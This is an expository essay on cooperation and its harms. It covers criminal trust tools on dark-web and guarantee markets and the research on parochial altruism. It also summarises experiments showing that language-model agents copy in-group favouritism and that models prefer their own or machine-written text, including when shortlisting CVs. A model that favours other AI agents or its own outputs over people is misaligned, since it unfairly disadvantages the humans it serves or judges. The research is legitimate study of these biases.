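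An agent usually can't check whether the total will rise. In the union example, this depends on what a worker is worth to the employer, which the employer has a reason to understate. If the true figure were 28 instead of 40, the employer would hire nine people at a wage of 19 and nobody at the union wage of 30. An agent also has trouble judging who did wrong first, and people who want its help may lie about that.

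A cautious developer could therefore have agents refuse agreements that harm outsiders unless the law provides an exemption they can verify, and refer doubtful cases to their principals. Such an agent would help freelancers bargain with a large client and refuse to help the bakers. It would also repeat the law's mistakes. In 1908 the US Supreme Court applied antitrust law to a hat makers' union that had organised a boycott, and an agent following this rule at the time would have refused to help the union.

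## Whether tools of trust strengthen criminal groups

Whether it is good for AI agents to be broadly skilled at cooperation depends partly on who gains from tools that let strangers trust each other. Criminals are a useful test case because they need trust at least as much as lawful businesses do and can't go to court when a partner breaks a promise.

### Why criminals have trouble trusting each other

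Suppose a buyer pays 100 in advance for something worth 130 to her that costs the seller 70 to supply. If he delivers, each gains 30. If he keeps the money and sends nothing, he gains 100 and she loses 100. A selfish seller who will never deal with her again keeps the money, and a buyer who foresees this doesn't pay. Diekmann and Przepiorka call this the trust game in *Die Expansion digitaler Märkte und die dunklen Seiten von Reputationssystemen*. They list repeated dealings, institutional rules and reputation as three solutions.

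Criminals have fewer of these remedies than other people. *Criminal clickbait*, a study of online advertisements for stolen data, points out that a cheated buyer can't turn to the police or an insurance company. The buyer's possible partners have already shown that they will break the law for money, and any of them could be an informer.

People who don't trust each other can pay somebody to enforce their deal. The sociologist Diego Gambetta argued in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) that the Mafia's main business is selling protection, including protection against being cheated. He quotes a cattle breeder who expected the butcher to cheat him and knew that the butcher expected the same of him. Both paid a mafioso a percentage to make them keep their word. The mafioso has a reason to maintain this distrust, since people who trusted each other wouldn't need him.

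In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), Gambetta examined how criminals recognise each other. A promise of loyalty proves little, because an informer can make it too. Committing a serious crime is better proof, because an undercover officer usually isn't allowed to do it. The crime also gives the gang evidence to use against the recruit. In this case, the gang builds trust by harming an outsider.

Other criminal groups write rules, such as the constitutions of early eighteenth-century pirate ships that the economist Peter Leeson described in *An-arrgh-chy* (2007). Crews elected their captain and could remove him. They also elected a quartermaster, who divided the loot and handed out punishments. Written articles set each man's share and his compensation for injuries. These rules protected sailors from a greedy captain, which made it easier to assemble a crew to rob merchants, who had no vote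 on the ship.

David Skarbek, a political economist, gives a similar account of Californian prison gangs in *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014). When prisons were small, inmates knew each other's reputations and an informal code was enough. As the prisons filled up, gangs took over its role. A gang answers for its members' debts, so a dealer can sell drugs on credit to a stranger if he knows the stranger's gang.

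### How an online drug market protects its customers

Silk Road, the first large online drug market, opened in early 2011 on the dark web, a part of the internet that people can reach only with software that hides their location. Customers paid in bitcoin. According to *Crypto communities as legal orders*, its creator first expected the site to be lawless, but it developed elaborate rules and ways to enforce them.

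*The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2017) describes the escrow system that Silk Road recommended. The buyer paid the platform, which held the money until she confirmed that the drugs had arrived. With escrow, a seller in the example above would earn nothing by sending nothing, so delivering would be the better choice. Sellers with a good reputation could sometimes ask for payment before delivery, known as "finalise early".

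Escrow lets the buyer cheat by receiving the drugs and denying that they arrived. *Ordinary people, criminals, addicts and recreational users*, a study of Swedish court cases, notes that market operators therefore also settle disputes. If the buyer says nothing, the platform usually pays the seller after a few weeks.

Buyers also rate the seller, much as they would on eBay. The magazine Nautilus reports an analysis of 184,804 pieces of Silk Road feedback, of which 97.8% gave four or five stars out of five. Some observers suspect that such scores are inflated, though customers of lawful sites give similarly high ratings.

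Even with these tools, everyone still has to trust the platform. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2022) reports that in March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then the largest market, blocked withdrawals, blamed technical difficulties and disappeared with about $34 million. A rough calculation shows why operators might be tempted to steal. Silk Road at its height sold a little over $100 million of drugs a year, which would bring in about $6 million at its original commission of 6.23%. The Evolution theft was worth more than five years of that income, and most platforms close within a year or so.

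Users could protect themselves with "multi-signature" escrow, in which the money moves only if two of the three parties (buyer, seller and platform) agree. Bhaskar and colleagues found that hardly anyone used it, possibly because it was too much trouble.

### What a good rating is worth to a drug dealer

Dafoe and colleagues support their warning about criminal reputation systems by citing *Order without Law* (Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, 2017), a study of Silk Road. Earlier evidence that reputation promotes cooperation came mostly from small experiments and from lawful websites, where customers can also go to court. On Silk Road, researchers could study ratings among traders who could not go to court.

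Przepiorka and colleagues tested how buyers' ratings affected the prices sellers charged and how fast they sold their stock. According to *Reputational Returns in Online Illegal Drug Trade* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025), they made prices comparable by keeping only seven kinds of drug and dropping listings in unusual quantities. Sellers with better ratings charged more and sold faster than sellers with bad ratings or none.

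Bhaskar and colleagues found much the same in over 1.5 million sales on several markets between 2013 and 2016. Few deals received bad ratings, and sellers who got them later lost many sales and often left the market.

Such comparisons can't fully separate the effect of a rating from everything else that buyers like about a good dealer. Evolution's disappearance offered a better test. Its sellers had done nothing to lose their ratings, but those who moved to Agora, the other large market, had to open new accounts with no ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert used the sellers' public encryption keys to match their accounts on the two sites.

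The sellers' prices fell by up to 9% on average. The drop was largest after seven to nine weeks and disappeared after about three months, the time a new seller typically needs to earn a high rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate that each seller lost about $4,800 in revenue, and that being known as a good seller instead of a newcomer is worth $1,650 a week.

The $4,800 also gives a rough idea of how large a theft a rating can deter. The sellers' rate of sales didn't change noticeably, so most of the lost revenue was lost profit. A seller who could collect much more than $4,800 in advance payments might do better to keep the money and start over under a new name. Ratings alone therefore protect small orders better than large ones, which helps explain why markets also use escrow.

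Later work suggests that ratings matter more for excluding cheats than for ranking honest dealers. *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (Cuevas and Christin, 2024) covers eight markets that operated between 2011 and 2023. The sellers who earned the most overall had typically made money quickly at the start, and feedback scores were not the main predictor of financial success. When nearly every seller has a high score, the score can't explain why some honest sellers do better than others. But the markets' reputation signals did help to identify potentially dishonest sellers.

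### What happens when a market closes

The FBI shut down Silk Road on 2 October 2013. Bhaskar and colleagues tracked the number of drug listings on the markets that replaced it.

| Date | Market | Drug listings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2013 | Silk Road | 13,000 |
| 17 October 2013 | Sheep Marketplace | 4,358 |
| 30 October 2013 | Sheep Marketplace | 8,457 |
| 8 December 2013 | Silk Road 2.0 | 1,450 |
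| January 2014 | Silk Road 2.0 | 10,228 |
| Early November 2014 | Three largest markets together | Almost 40,000 |

Sheep Marketplace's owners soon vanished with their users' money. Another market, Black Market Reloaded, couldn't handle the extra traffic, but it announced its closure in advance and gave users time to withdraw their funds. Silk Road 2.0 opened 34 days after the original Silk Road closed. Listings don't measure sales, and news coverage of the raid may have attracted customers, but closing Silk Road clearly didn't end the trade.

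Police closed Silk Road 2.0 on 5 November 2014, after an FBI agent had gained enough trust on the site to become an administrator. Evolution and Agora then took a larger share of the market. When Evolution's operators stole their users' money, many of its sellers moved to Agora. Bhaskar and colleagues found no evidence that these closures had deterred buyers or sellers.

One reason for the quick recovery is that sellers can carry part of their reputation with them. Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter (2020), in *Reputation transferability across contexts*, linked more than 7,500 seller accounts on three markets, with 2.5 million feedback messages from three years. Sellers who moved to another market and proved they were the same person did better than newcomers. This fits with the losses of the Evolution sellers, who fell below their old position but could still be ahead of newcomers. The sellers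 who kept their old identities were mostly the successful ones, so closures may also concentrate the trade among fewer sellers.

### Guarantee marketplaces

Newer "guarantee" marketplaces apply the same tools to fraud, where the victims are clearer than in drug sales, because drug buyers are willing customers. The largest, Huione Guarantee, belonged to a Cambodian financial group and operated through the messaging app Telegram. Its merchants sold money laundering, stolen personal data and other services to people who ran online investment scams. The platform took deposits from merchants and held customers' payments until a job was done, so scammers and money launderers who had never met could work together and divide the savings of people who had no part in the arrangement. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated in May 2025 that the marketplace had handled at least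 $27 billion since 2021.

On 1 May 2025 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network proposed to cut the Huione group off from American banks. It said the group had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. Telegram closed the marketplace's channels about two weeks later, and much of the business moved to Tudou Guarantee, a rival in which Huione already owned a stake. The Treasury finalized the measure in October. In January 2026 Elliptic reported that Tudou appeared to be closing its public groups too.

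The trade moved elsewhere as quickly as it had after Silk Road was shut down. But these marketplaces depended on an ordinary messaging app, so a lawful company could interrupt them in a day. Scammers seem to have accepted that risk to reach more customers.

### Attacks on a group's reputation

Police usually fight online criminal markets with arrests and takedowns. *Cooperation and distrust in extra-legal networks* (Sebagh, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2022) examined another option, attacking the reputations of the markets' users.

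Ransomware groups are an obvious target. They lock a victim's computers, or threaten to publish its files, and demand payment. Many groups rent their software to "affiliates", who carry out the break-ins and share the ransom. The affiliates have to trust the group to pay them, and victims have to believe that paying will unlock their computers or keep their files private.

In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other police forces took control of the systems of LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. They used LockBit's own website to publish evidence against it, including proof that it had kept data it had promised to delete for victims who paid. Affiliates who logged in found a message saying that the police had information about them. In May the police named the man they believed to be the leader, who had prided himself on his anonymity. The British agency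 said that active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69 and that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%.

These figures come from the agency that ran the operation. The agency had also seized LockBit's servers, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the lost reputation. Affiliates could also join another group. LockBit was back online within days and released a new version of its software in September 2025.

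Criminals sometimes do this kind of damage to themselves. In March 2024 another group, ALPHV, received a $22 million ransom after an attack on the American company Change Healthcare, then disappeared without paying the affiliate who had carried it out. Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments worldwide fell by about 35% in 2024. Distrust may have contributed, along with better backups and more victims refusing to pay.

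Dutch police had tried a different trick in 2017, when they secretly ran a drug market called Hansa for almost a month. When American authorities closed its larger rival, AlphaBay, many users fled to Hansa, where the police were recording their details. After that, a seller looking for a new market had to wonder whether the police ran it. But the European Union's drugs agency later questioned the operation's effect, because total trade didn't appear to have fallen.

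Reputations also depend on places where people can look them up. *Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion* notes that the markets lost much of their shared information when police shut the website DeepDotWeb and Reddit closed a large forum. Sellers can keep their encryption keys after such a closure, but buyers find it harder to learn the reputations of the sellers who hold them.

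### Whether order among criminals protects anyone else

Criminals who trust each other may fight less. In Skarbek's account, prison gangs have a reason to prevent riots, because a lockdown stops the drug trade. Customers see less risk of violence in online drug markets than in open street markets. Bhaskar and colleagues found that drugs sold online seem less adulterated than those sold on the street, probably because customers can report bad ones.

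But criminal groups that make peace with each other may take more from their victims. In *Market Structure and Extortion*, Brown, Montero, Schmidt-Padilla and Sviatschi study a 2016 pact in which gangs in El Salvador agreed to stop attacking each other. They report that violence fell sharply, but that extortion payments rose by 15% to 20% where the gangs had competed. Using the records of a large distributor of consumer goods and medicines, they found that much of the cost reached shops and consumers. Medicine prices rose, and so did hospital visits for chronic illnesses. The gangs had solved their dilemma as the two bakers did, but with the important difference that fewer people died in gang violence.

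Illegality limits what trust can achieve. Peter Reuter argued in *Disorganized Crime* (1983) that illegal businesses tend to stay small because their owners can't enforce contracts or borrow openly, and every extra employee is a possible witness. The online drug trade fits this fairly well. *Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion* calls it a "definite minority" of the drug market, worth around €750,000 a day on sites that serve Europe. Huione Guarantee was far larger, which suggests that escrow can weaken this limit when the authorities leave a platform alone for several years.

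### How much lawful trade gains

The same tools support far more lawful trade. Diekmann and Przepiorka note that people complete billions of transactions on internet platforms every year, and they credit reputation systems with much of this success. Medieval merchants used similar methods. At the fairs of Champagne, private judges kept records of disputes, and a trader who ignored a judgment risked exclusion from future business.

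The volume of lawful trade doesn't settle the question, because lawful traders have other protection. A customer whose parcel never arrives can often get her money back from her bank, while a drug buyer may have nothing but the rating and the escrow. Suppose a rating system makes possible 1% of a billion lawful sales and half of a million criminal ones. It then adds 10 million lawful sales and 500,000 criminal ones. It does more good than harm unless the average criminal sale does over 20 times as much harm as the average lawful one does good. (These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.)

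Some evidence suggests that ratings are worth more in illegal markets. Eschenbaum and Liebert's estimate is larger than most estimates for lawful sites. However, when they used the simpler statistical methods common in research on lawful sites, they found little or no effect on drug prices either, so the difference may come from the method. Jiao, Przepiorka and Buskens (2021) acknowledge in *Reputation effects in peer-to-peer online markets* that the evidence on lawful markets is inconsistent.

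Dafoe and colleagues suggest that reputation systems may favour honesty over deception, and the drug markets support this. But the honesty is between buyer and seller, and people outside the sale can't leave reviews. Even harm to the buyer goes unrecorded if she can't detect it. Diekmann and Przepiorka give the example of a child's toy that releases toxic chemicals, which the buyer doesn't notice and so doesn't mention in her review.

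The evidence suggests that ratings and escrow help criminals cooperate even without courts, and that closing one market rarely stops the trade for long. It doesn't show that these tools help criminals more than they help everyone else.

Whether these tools strengthen criminal groups also depends heavily on who controls them. Police got into Silk Road 2.0, Hansa and LockBit through their central systems, and Telegram could close Huione's channels because it ran the app. Multi-signature escrow would have protected Evolution's users from theft, because the operators couldn't have moved the money alone. It would also make a criminal market's funds harder for police to seize by taking over the platform.

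## Whether loyalty to a group brings hostility to outsiders

Gambetta describes gang recruits who can prove their loyalty by harming outsiders. Some researchers think that human evolution also linked loyalty to hostility. They use the term "parochial altruism" for costly help to one's own group combined with hostility to other groups. If loyalty reliably brings hostility, training AI agents to be loyal teammates could make them dangerous to everyone outside the team.

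### How war could favour altruists

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, used a computer model to show that self-sacrifice for one's group and hostility to outsiders could have spread together among early humans, though neither would have survived alone. Natural selection should remove people who make sacrifices for their group, since others get the benefit, and people who are hostile to their neighbours, since they miss chances to trade and may die in a fight.

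Everyone in the model is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant.

| Type | Pays to help the group | Gains from peaceful contact with other groups | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |

Only parochial altruists fight, because a hostile person who isn't altruistic won't risk death for the group. In a group of 26, each altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares. Her own share is less than 0.001, so she loses about 0.009. If two groups are at peace, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, or up to 0.026. Tolerant non-altruists therefore do best within any group and leave the most children.

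War can reverse this. In each generation the program pairs up the groups. The chance that a pair stays peaceful is the tolerant share of one group multiplied by the tolerant share of the other, so if half of each group is tolerant, they are hostile three times out of four. The chance that hostility turns into war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. If fighters make up 70% of one group and 50% of the other, a hostile meeting leads to war 20% of the time. The stronger group wins 60% of these wars and the rest are draws. Each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying. If the weaker group loses, half of its surviving members die too, and the winners' children replace the dead.

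Parochial altruists, who help their own group and are hostile to outsiders, do worse than other members of their group, but in war, groups with many of them replace groups with few. Altruists who were not hostile would start no wars, so free riders in their own group would displace them. People who were only hostile would give up trade with outsiders but would not fight them.

*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the accompanying description of the program, describes a simulation in which each run began with 20 groups that had no altruists or parochials, and lasted 50,000 generations. A quarter of each group migrated every generation. The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about two thirds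 of people were parochial altruists and about three quarters of meetings were hostile. War then killed 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of the rate Choi and Bowles estimate for early humans from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. A switch from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

In the model, children inherit loyalty and hostility to outsiders independently, and being loyal doesn't make a person hostile. The traits become common together because groups that have both destroy groups that don't. A developer who made teams of agents compete and copied the winners might create a similar selection pressure, but training a single team on a shared task wouldn't.

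### Doubts about the evolutionary story

Choi and Bowles acknowledge that nobody has found the genes their model assumes. They claim only that such genes, if they existed, could have evolved in this way. In their model, larger groups or more migration between groups make the groups more alike, which leads to fewer wars and fewer parochial altruists.

Rusch (2014), in *The evolutionary interplay of intergroup conflict and altruism in humans*, describes two ways such models can mislead. Fighters may benefit directly because a winning group protects them too, in which case their fighting isn't purely altruistic. Assumptions about war can also make the members of a group close relatives, so help among kin explains part of the result. Choi and Bowles had anticipated both objections. They found that a parochial altruist would have many more children by switching to another type, even though his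 group would then be more likely to lose. They also argued that kinship plays little part because groups are fairly large, and people migrate and choose partners at random. Their reply about kinship is weaker, because when a victorious group's children fill a defeated group's land, they share recent ancestors whether or not anyone prefers relatives.

*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now consider the genetic version of the model implausible. A cultural version remains possible, in which living through conflict makes people more generous to their own group and more hostile to others within a lifetime or a few generations.

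Evidence about people today offers little support for the original model. If selection between groups had produced parochial altruism, people should help their own group unconditionally and attack other groups without provocation or hope of gain. Those who help most should also be the most aggressive. Yamagishi and Mifune (2016), in *Parochial altruism*, compared these predictions with results from laboratory experiments. They found no support for unconditional help, mostly evidence against unprovoked attacks, and mixed evidence on whether more helpful people are more aggressive.

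Hostility also varies a great deal. Pisor and Ross (2023), in *Parochial altruism*, report differences between individuals, situations and groups, and warn that researchers' expectations and methods affect how much they find. A field study of Afrocolombian and Emberá residents, *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (2025), found large differences between communities. Where parochial altruism appeared, it seemed to come from people's views about which group was in greater economic need, not from group identity itself.

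### Favouring insiders and harming outsiders

Choi and Bowles hoped to explain an experiment that Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr conducted in 2006 with members of different language groups in Papua New Guinea. One person decided how much money to give another, and a third could pay to punish the giver, who lost three units for each unit the punisher spent. People gave more to members of their own language group, and they punished an ungenerous outsider more severely when the victim was one of their own.

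Choi and Bowles interpret this as parochial altruism because the punishers paid to make outsiders poorer. But the outsiders had first treated someone badly, so the punishers may have wanted to defend a fellow member. Someone who would never attack a neighbouring group might still defend a member of their own.

To separate such motives, it helps to write down how much a person cares about each side. Böhm and colleagues use the formula

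$$u = x + \alpha x_i + \gamma x_o,$$

where $x$ is the person's own payoff, $x_i$ is an insider's and $x_o$ is an outsider's. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ show how much the person values the other two payoffs. Someone favours insiders if $\gamma$ is smaller than $\alpha$, but is hostile to outsiders only if $\gamma$ is negative.

Suppose a person can pay 1 to give an insider 3, but this takes 3 from an outsider. Someone with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ wishes outsiders well but pays anyway, because she values the insider's gain at 1.5 and the outsider's loss at only -0.3. Someone with $\alpha = 0$ and $\gamma = -0.5$ doesn't care about insiders, and pays because hurting the outsider is worth 1.5 to him. If both can instead give the insider 3 for the same price without hurting anyone, she will do that, but he will still choose to hurt the outsider. An observer can't tell them apart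 without offering the harmless option. The two bakers also don't need to dislike their customers to harm them, since not caring about them is enough.

In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv published a game in which players can help their own group without harming the other. Players in two groups can keep their money or put it in one of two pools. Suppose each group has three members and a player has a token worth 2 to her. If she puts it in the within-group pool, every member of her group receives 1, including her. The between-group pool does the same but also takes 1 from every member of the other group. Either way, she loses 1 and her group gains 1 in total, so a score that counted only her group would be the same for both choices. The total for all six players, however, rises by 1 with the within-group pool and falls by 2 with the between-group pool.

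Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv found that players put nearly everything they contributed into the harmless pool. When group members could talk first, they contributed more to that pool but not to the harmful one. These players were loyal to their group without being hostile to outsiders, though the stakes were small and the groups had no history of conflict.

Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018), in *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups*, added the option of helping both groups. People still tended to help only their own group. Those who generally cared about others did so as long as it didn't hurt the other group, while more selfish people did so regardless.

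In a 2014 meta-analysis of cooperation experiments, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu found a small to medium tendency to cooperate more with insiders than with outsiders. Comparisons with strangers whose group was unknown suggested that this difference came from treating insiders better rather than treating outsiders worse.

Some experiments can't separate loyalty to a group from hostility to outsiders. Houf and Schwieren (2026), in *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, asked 376 students to roll a die 60 times in private and hand out tokens according to a rule, which they could break without anyone knowing. Students favoured their own group at the other group's expense. But any token given to one group was unavailable to the other, so students couldn't favour insiders without harming outsiders.

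### Whether the most loyal people are the most hostile

*An experiment on individual 'parochial altruism'* (Corr, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues, 2015) found no connection between how generous people were to members of their own group and how much less generous they were to another group. It therefore gives no evidence that the people who do most for their group are more hostile to outsiders than others are.

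Böhm and colleagues measured loyalty to insiders and hostility to outsiders separately in five studies with 1,121 people. Each participant divided money between themselves and an insider, and then between an insider and an outsider. In four of the studies, people who gave up more of their own money for insiders also tended to divide money more evenly between insiders and outsiders, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62. If loyalty brought hostility, these correlations would be negative. In each measurement, at most about 6% of participants fell into the strongly parochial category.

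People's attitudes to insiders and outsiders both helped to predict harm. In a game between 193 supporters of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, players could help their own side only by hurting the other. The players who contributed most were those who gave generously to insiders and also valued outsiders less. In another game, 425 supporters of the two main American parties could contribute to a pool that hurt the other side and to one that did not. Generous people who valued outsiders less again gave more to the harmful pool, but the two attitudes and basic personal details explained only 4% of the variation in these contributions. The attitudes alone explained 21% of the variation in contributions to the harmless pool.

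The fourth study took place among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, whose fights with neighbouring peoples are often deadly. Of the 61 participants from a border area, 54% had recently been involved in violence, compared with 16% of the 50 who lived further away. Those near the border were more generous to fellow Nyangatom but no more parochial. Across both places, 100 of the 111 participants moderately favoured insiders over the hostile neighbours, and generosity was not correlated with even-handedness.

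In the last study, 236 Americans chose between members of several pairs of groups, such as Christians and Muslims or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters. They were slightly more parochial when they saw more conflict between the groups, but no more generous to insiders. Conflict therefore seemed to affect generosity in Ethiopia and parochialism in the United States, whereas Choi and Bowles would expect the two to rise together. The comparisons can't establish causes, because people weren't randomly assigned to conflicts.

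Hostility to outsiders may depend more on what people expect from the other group than on how much they love their own. In *Parochial reciprocity*, Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023) let people pay to help their group and then decide, at no extra cost, whether to also harm the other group. People who valued their own group more were no more likely to do harm. People who expected an attack were more likely to do harm, but only when the other group was able to attack. This resembles the security dilemma between states.

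Loyalty can still lead people to join a fight that fear or leaders have started. Böhm (2016), in *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, calls the experimental evidence on parochial altruism mixed. But the evidence from humans gives little reason to think that making someone more loyal will by itself make them want to hurt outsiders.

### Language models in arbitrary groups

In the early 1970s the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred. The boys favoured their own group when they handed out money, and some gave it less than they could have to widen its lead over the other group. Researchers call this a minimal-group experiment because the members of each group share little more than a label.

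Language models can show a similar bias, but the bias depends heavily on how researchers test for it. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 simulated societies. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Circle and Square. For ten rounds, each agent divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and saw a record of some of the other agents' choices. Each agent then made separate test decisions, some with the record and some without it.

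In earlier minimal-group tests of language models, the agent had to give all its points away. Chen compared this with a version in which the agent could keep points for itself. Favouritism is the number of points given to the insider minus the number given to the outsider. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Effect of label alone, free choice | Effect of label alone, costly choice | Added by shared history, costly choice | Favouritism after seeing each group favour itself | Favouritism after seeing own group favour the other |
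|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.97 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 8.96 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.61 | −6.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 5.74 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.83 | −3.23 |

Twelve OpenAI models strongly favoured their own group in the free choice. When giving meant losing points of their own, the median effect of the label on these models fell from about 6 points to about 2. Part of the original effect came from the wording. GPT-4.1 mini gave one side all 10 points in over half of its free choices, but in 25% after Chen deleted a sentence reminding the agent that it would receive nothing either way.

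Shared history mattered more when the giver had to give something up. It added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect also extended to strangers who carried a group's label but had not played in the earlier rounds.

To find out why, Chen replaced the real record with invented ones (the last two columns of the table). When agents saw everyone divide points equally, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 on every model. When they saw their own group favour the other side, agents on all 18 models did the same. The agents were mostly copying their group. If one insider had been stingy to them and one outsider generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider.

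The three newest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, divided points evenly in the ordinary societies. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies, partly because every agent in its society was a copy of Astra and so it saw only even divisions. When the record showed each group favouring itself, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points. This depended on seeing others do it, since a record of only Astra's own past favouritism produced a gap of 0.2 points. A group of Astra agents that treats outsiders fairly might therefore stop doing so if it joined agents that favour their own groups.

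Opus 5.5 was harder to turn against outsiders. It copied a group that favoured the other side but hardly copied one that favoured its own side. Copying can therefore be stronger in one direction than the other, though Chen doesn't show why.

Chen also tested how agents reacted to mistreatment. In one invented continuation, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. This had no consistent effect on favouritism, which rose by 2.4 points for GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 for GPT-5.1. When two members of the agent's own group targeted the agent instead, most models kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points, giving little to either group.

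The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each result comes from only four to eight societies. A plainer wording of the prompt eliminated the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, and Chen makes the stronger claim about history only for nine of the OpenAI models, where the effect appeared under every wording. All the groups consisted of AI agents, so the results don't show how agents would treat an outside group of people.

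More importantly, the worst the agents could do to an outsider was give them no points. They could spend points to change teams, display a badge or publicly disown a member, but not to hurt the other group. The results therefore can't distinguish an agent with $\gamma = 0$ in the earlier formula, which ignores outsiders' losses, from one with a negative $\gamma$, which would spend points to cause them.

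A better test could use Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv's two pools, one of which harms the other group. If agents chose the harmful pool when the harmless one helped their own group just as much, they would be showing hostility and not just loyalty. Researchers could also give the agents records in which their group had regularly attacked the other. Chen's results suggest that many models might copy the attacks. But taking points from someone is more obviously wrong than sharing unevenly, so models that copied the unequal sharing might still refuse to attack.

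## Whether AI agents cooperate more readily with each other than with people

Chen's experiments leave open whether AI agents would side with each other against people. Three claims are easy to confuse. Language models may prefer text written by a language model. They may treat a partner better if they believe it is an AI rather than a person. And two AI agents may cooperate more than an agent and a person do. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a model might prefer machine-written text and still treat people fairly, and two agents might cooperate well simply because each can predict the other. Only the second claim, if true, would mean that agents exclude people because they are people.

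### Preference for machine-written text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to recommend one of two items based on their descriptions. Both descriptions were of the same item, but a person had written one and a language model the other. The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models saw each pair twice, in opposite orders.

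To check whether machine-written text was simply better, Laurito and colleagues had 13 research assistants make similar choices without knowing which texts were machine-written. The table shows how often people and models chose the machine-written version.

| Item | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people |
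|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap is large for products and smaller for papers, and there is no gap for films that GPT-3.5 described. These figures may understate the models' true preference, because some models tend to pick whichever item comes first. If a model did this 80% of the time and chose the machine-written text in 90% of the remaining cases, its measured preference would be only 58%.

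The human comparison is weak, since only six people judged each kind of item. Other studies suggest that people often like machine-written text too. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred research abstracts that a model had edited, while 27% to 28% preferred each of the alternatives, entirely human-written and entirely machine-written abstracts. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found that AI advertisements beat human ones even after a deduction for people's dislike of ads they recognised as AI-made. Some of the models' apparent bias may therefore be a preference that many people share.

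Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) controlled for quality more carefully in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They started with 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots became common. Each model wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the CV, then chose between its own summary and the original. After adjusting for length, tone and other features of the writing, they found that the five larger models chose their own summary between 67 and 82 percentage points more often than the human one. GPT-4o had the largest gap, 82 points, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time if the two were equally good.

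They also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, a model shortlisted four of ten CVs. The ten CVs came from five candidates, each with one version that used the original summary and one that used the model's. Across the occupations, the versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted.

This preference doesn't amount to loyalty among AI models. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points. Xu and colleagues used human judgements of quality as the standard and found that no model had a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's.

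Instructions can also weaken the preference. Telling the models to ignore who wrote a summary reduced the gap from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut GPT-4o's gap from 82 to 30. Two judges that chose at random would have halved it to 41, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the panel chose better candidates.

Training can reverse such a preference, at least in the models that search engines use to find relevant passages. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports that one such model strongly favoured human passages after training on human text, and machine-written passages after training on a machine-written version of the same collection. Results from old chatbots may therefore not hold for new ones. All the models that Laurito, Xu and their colleagues tested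 date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on 2026 models.

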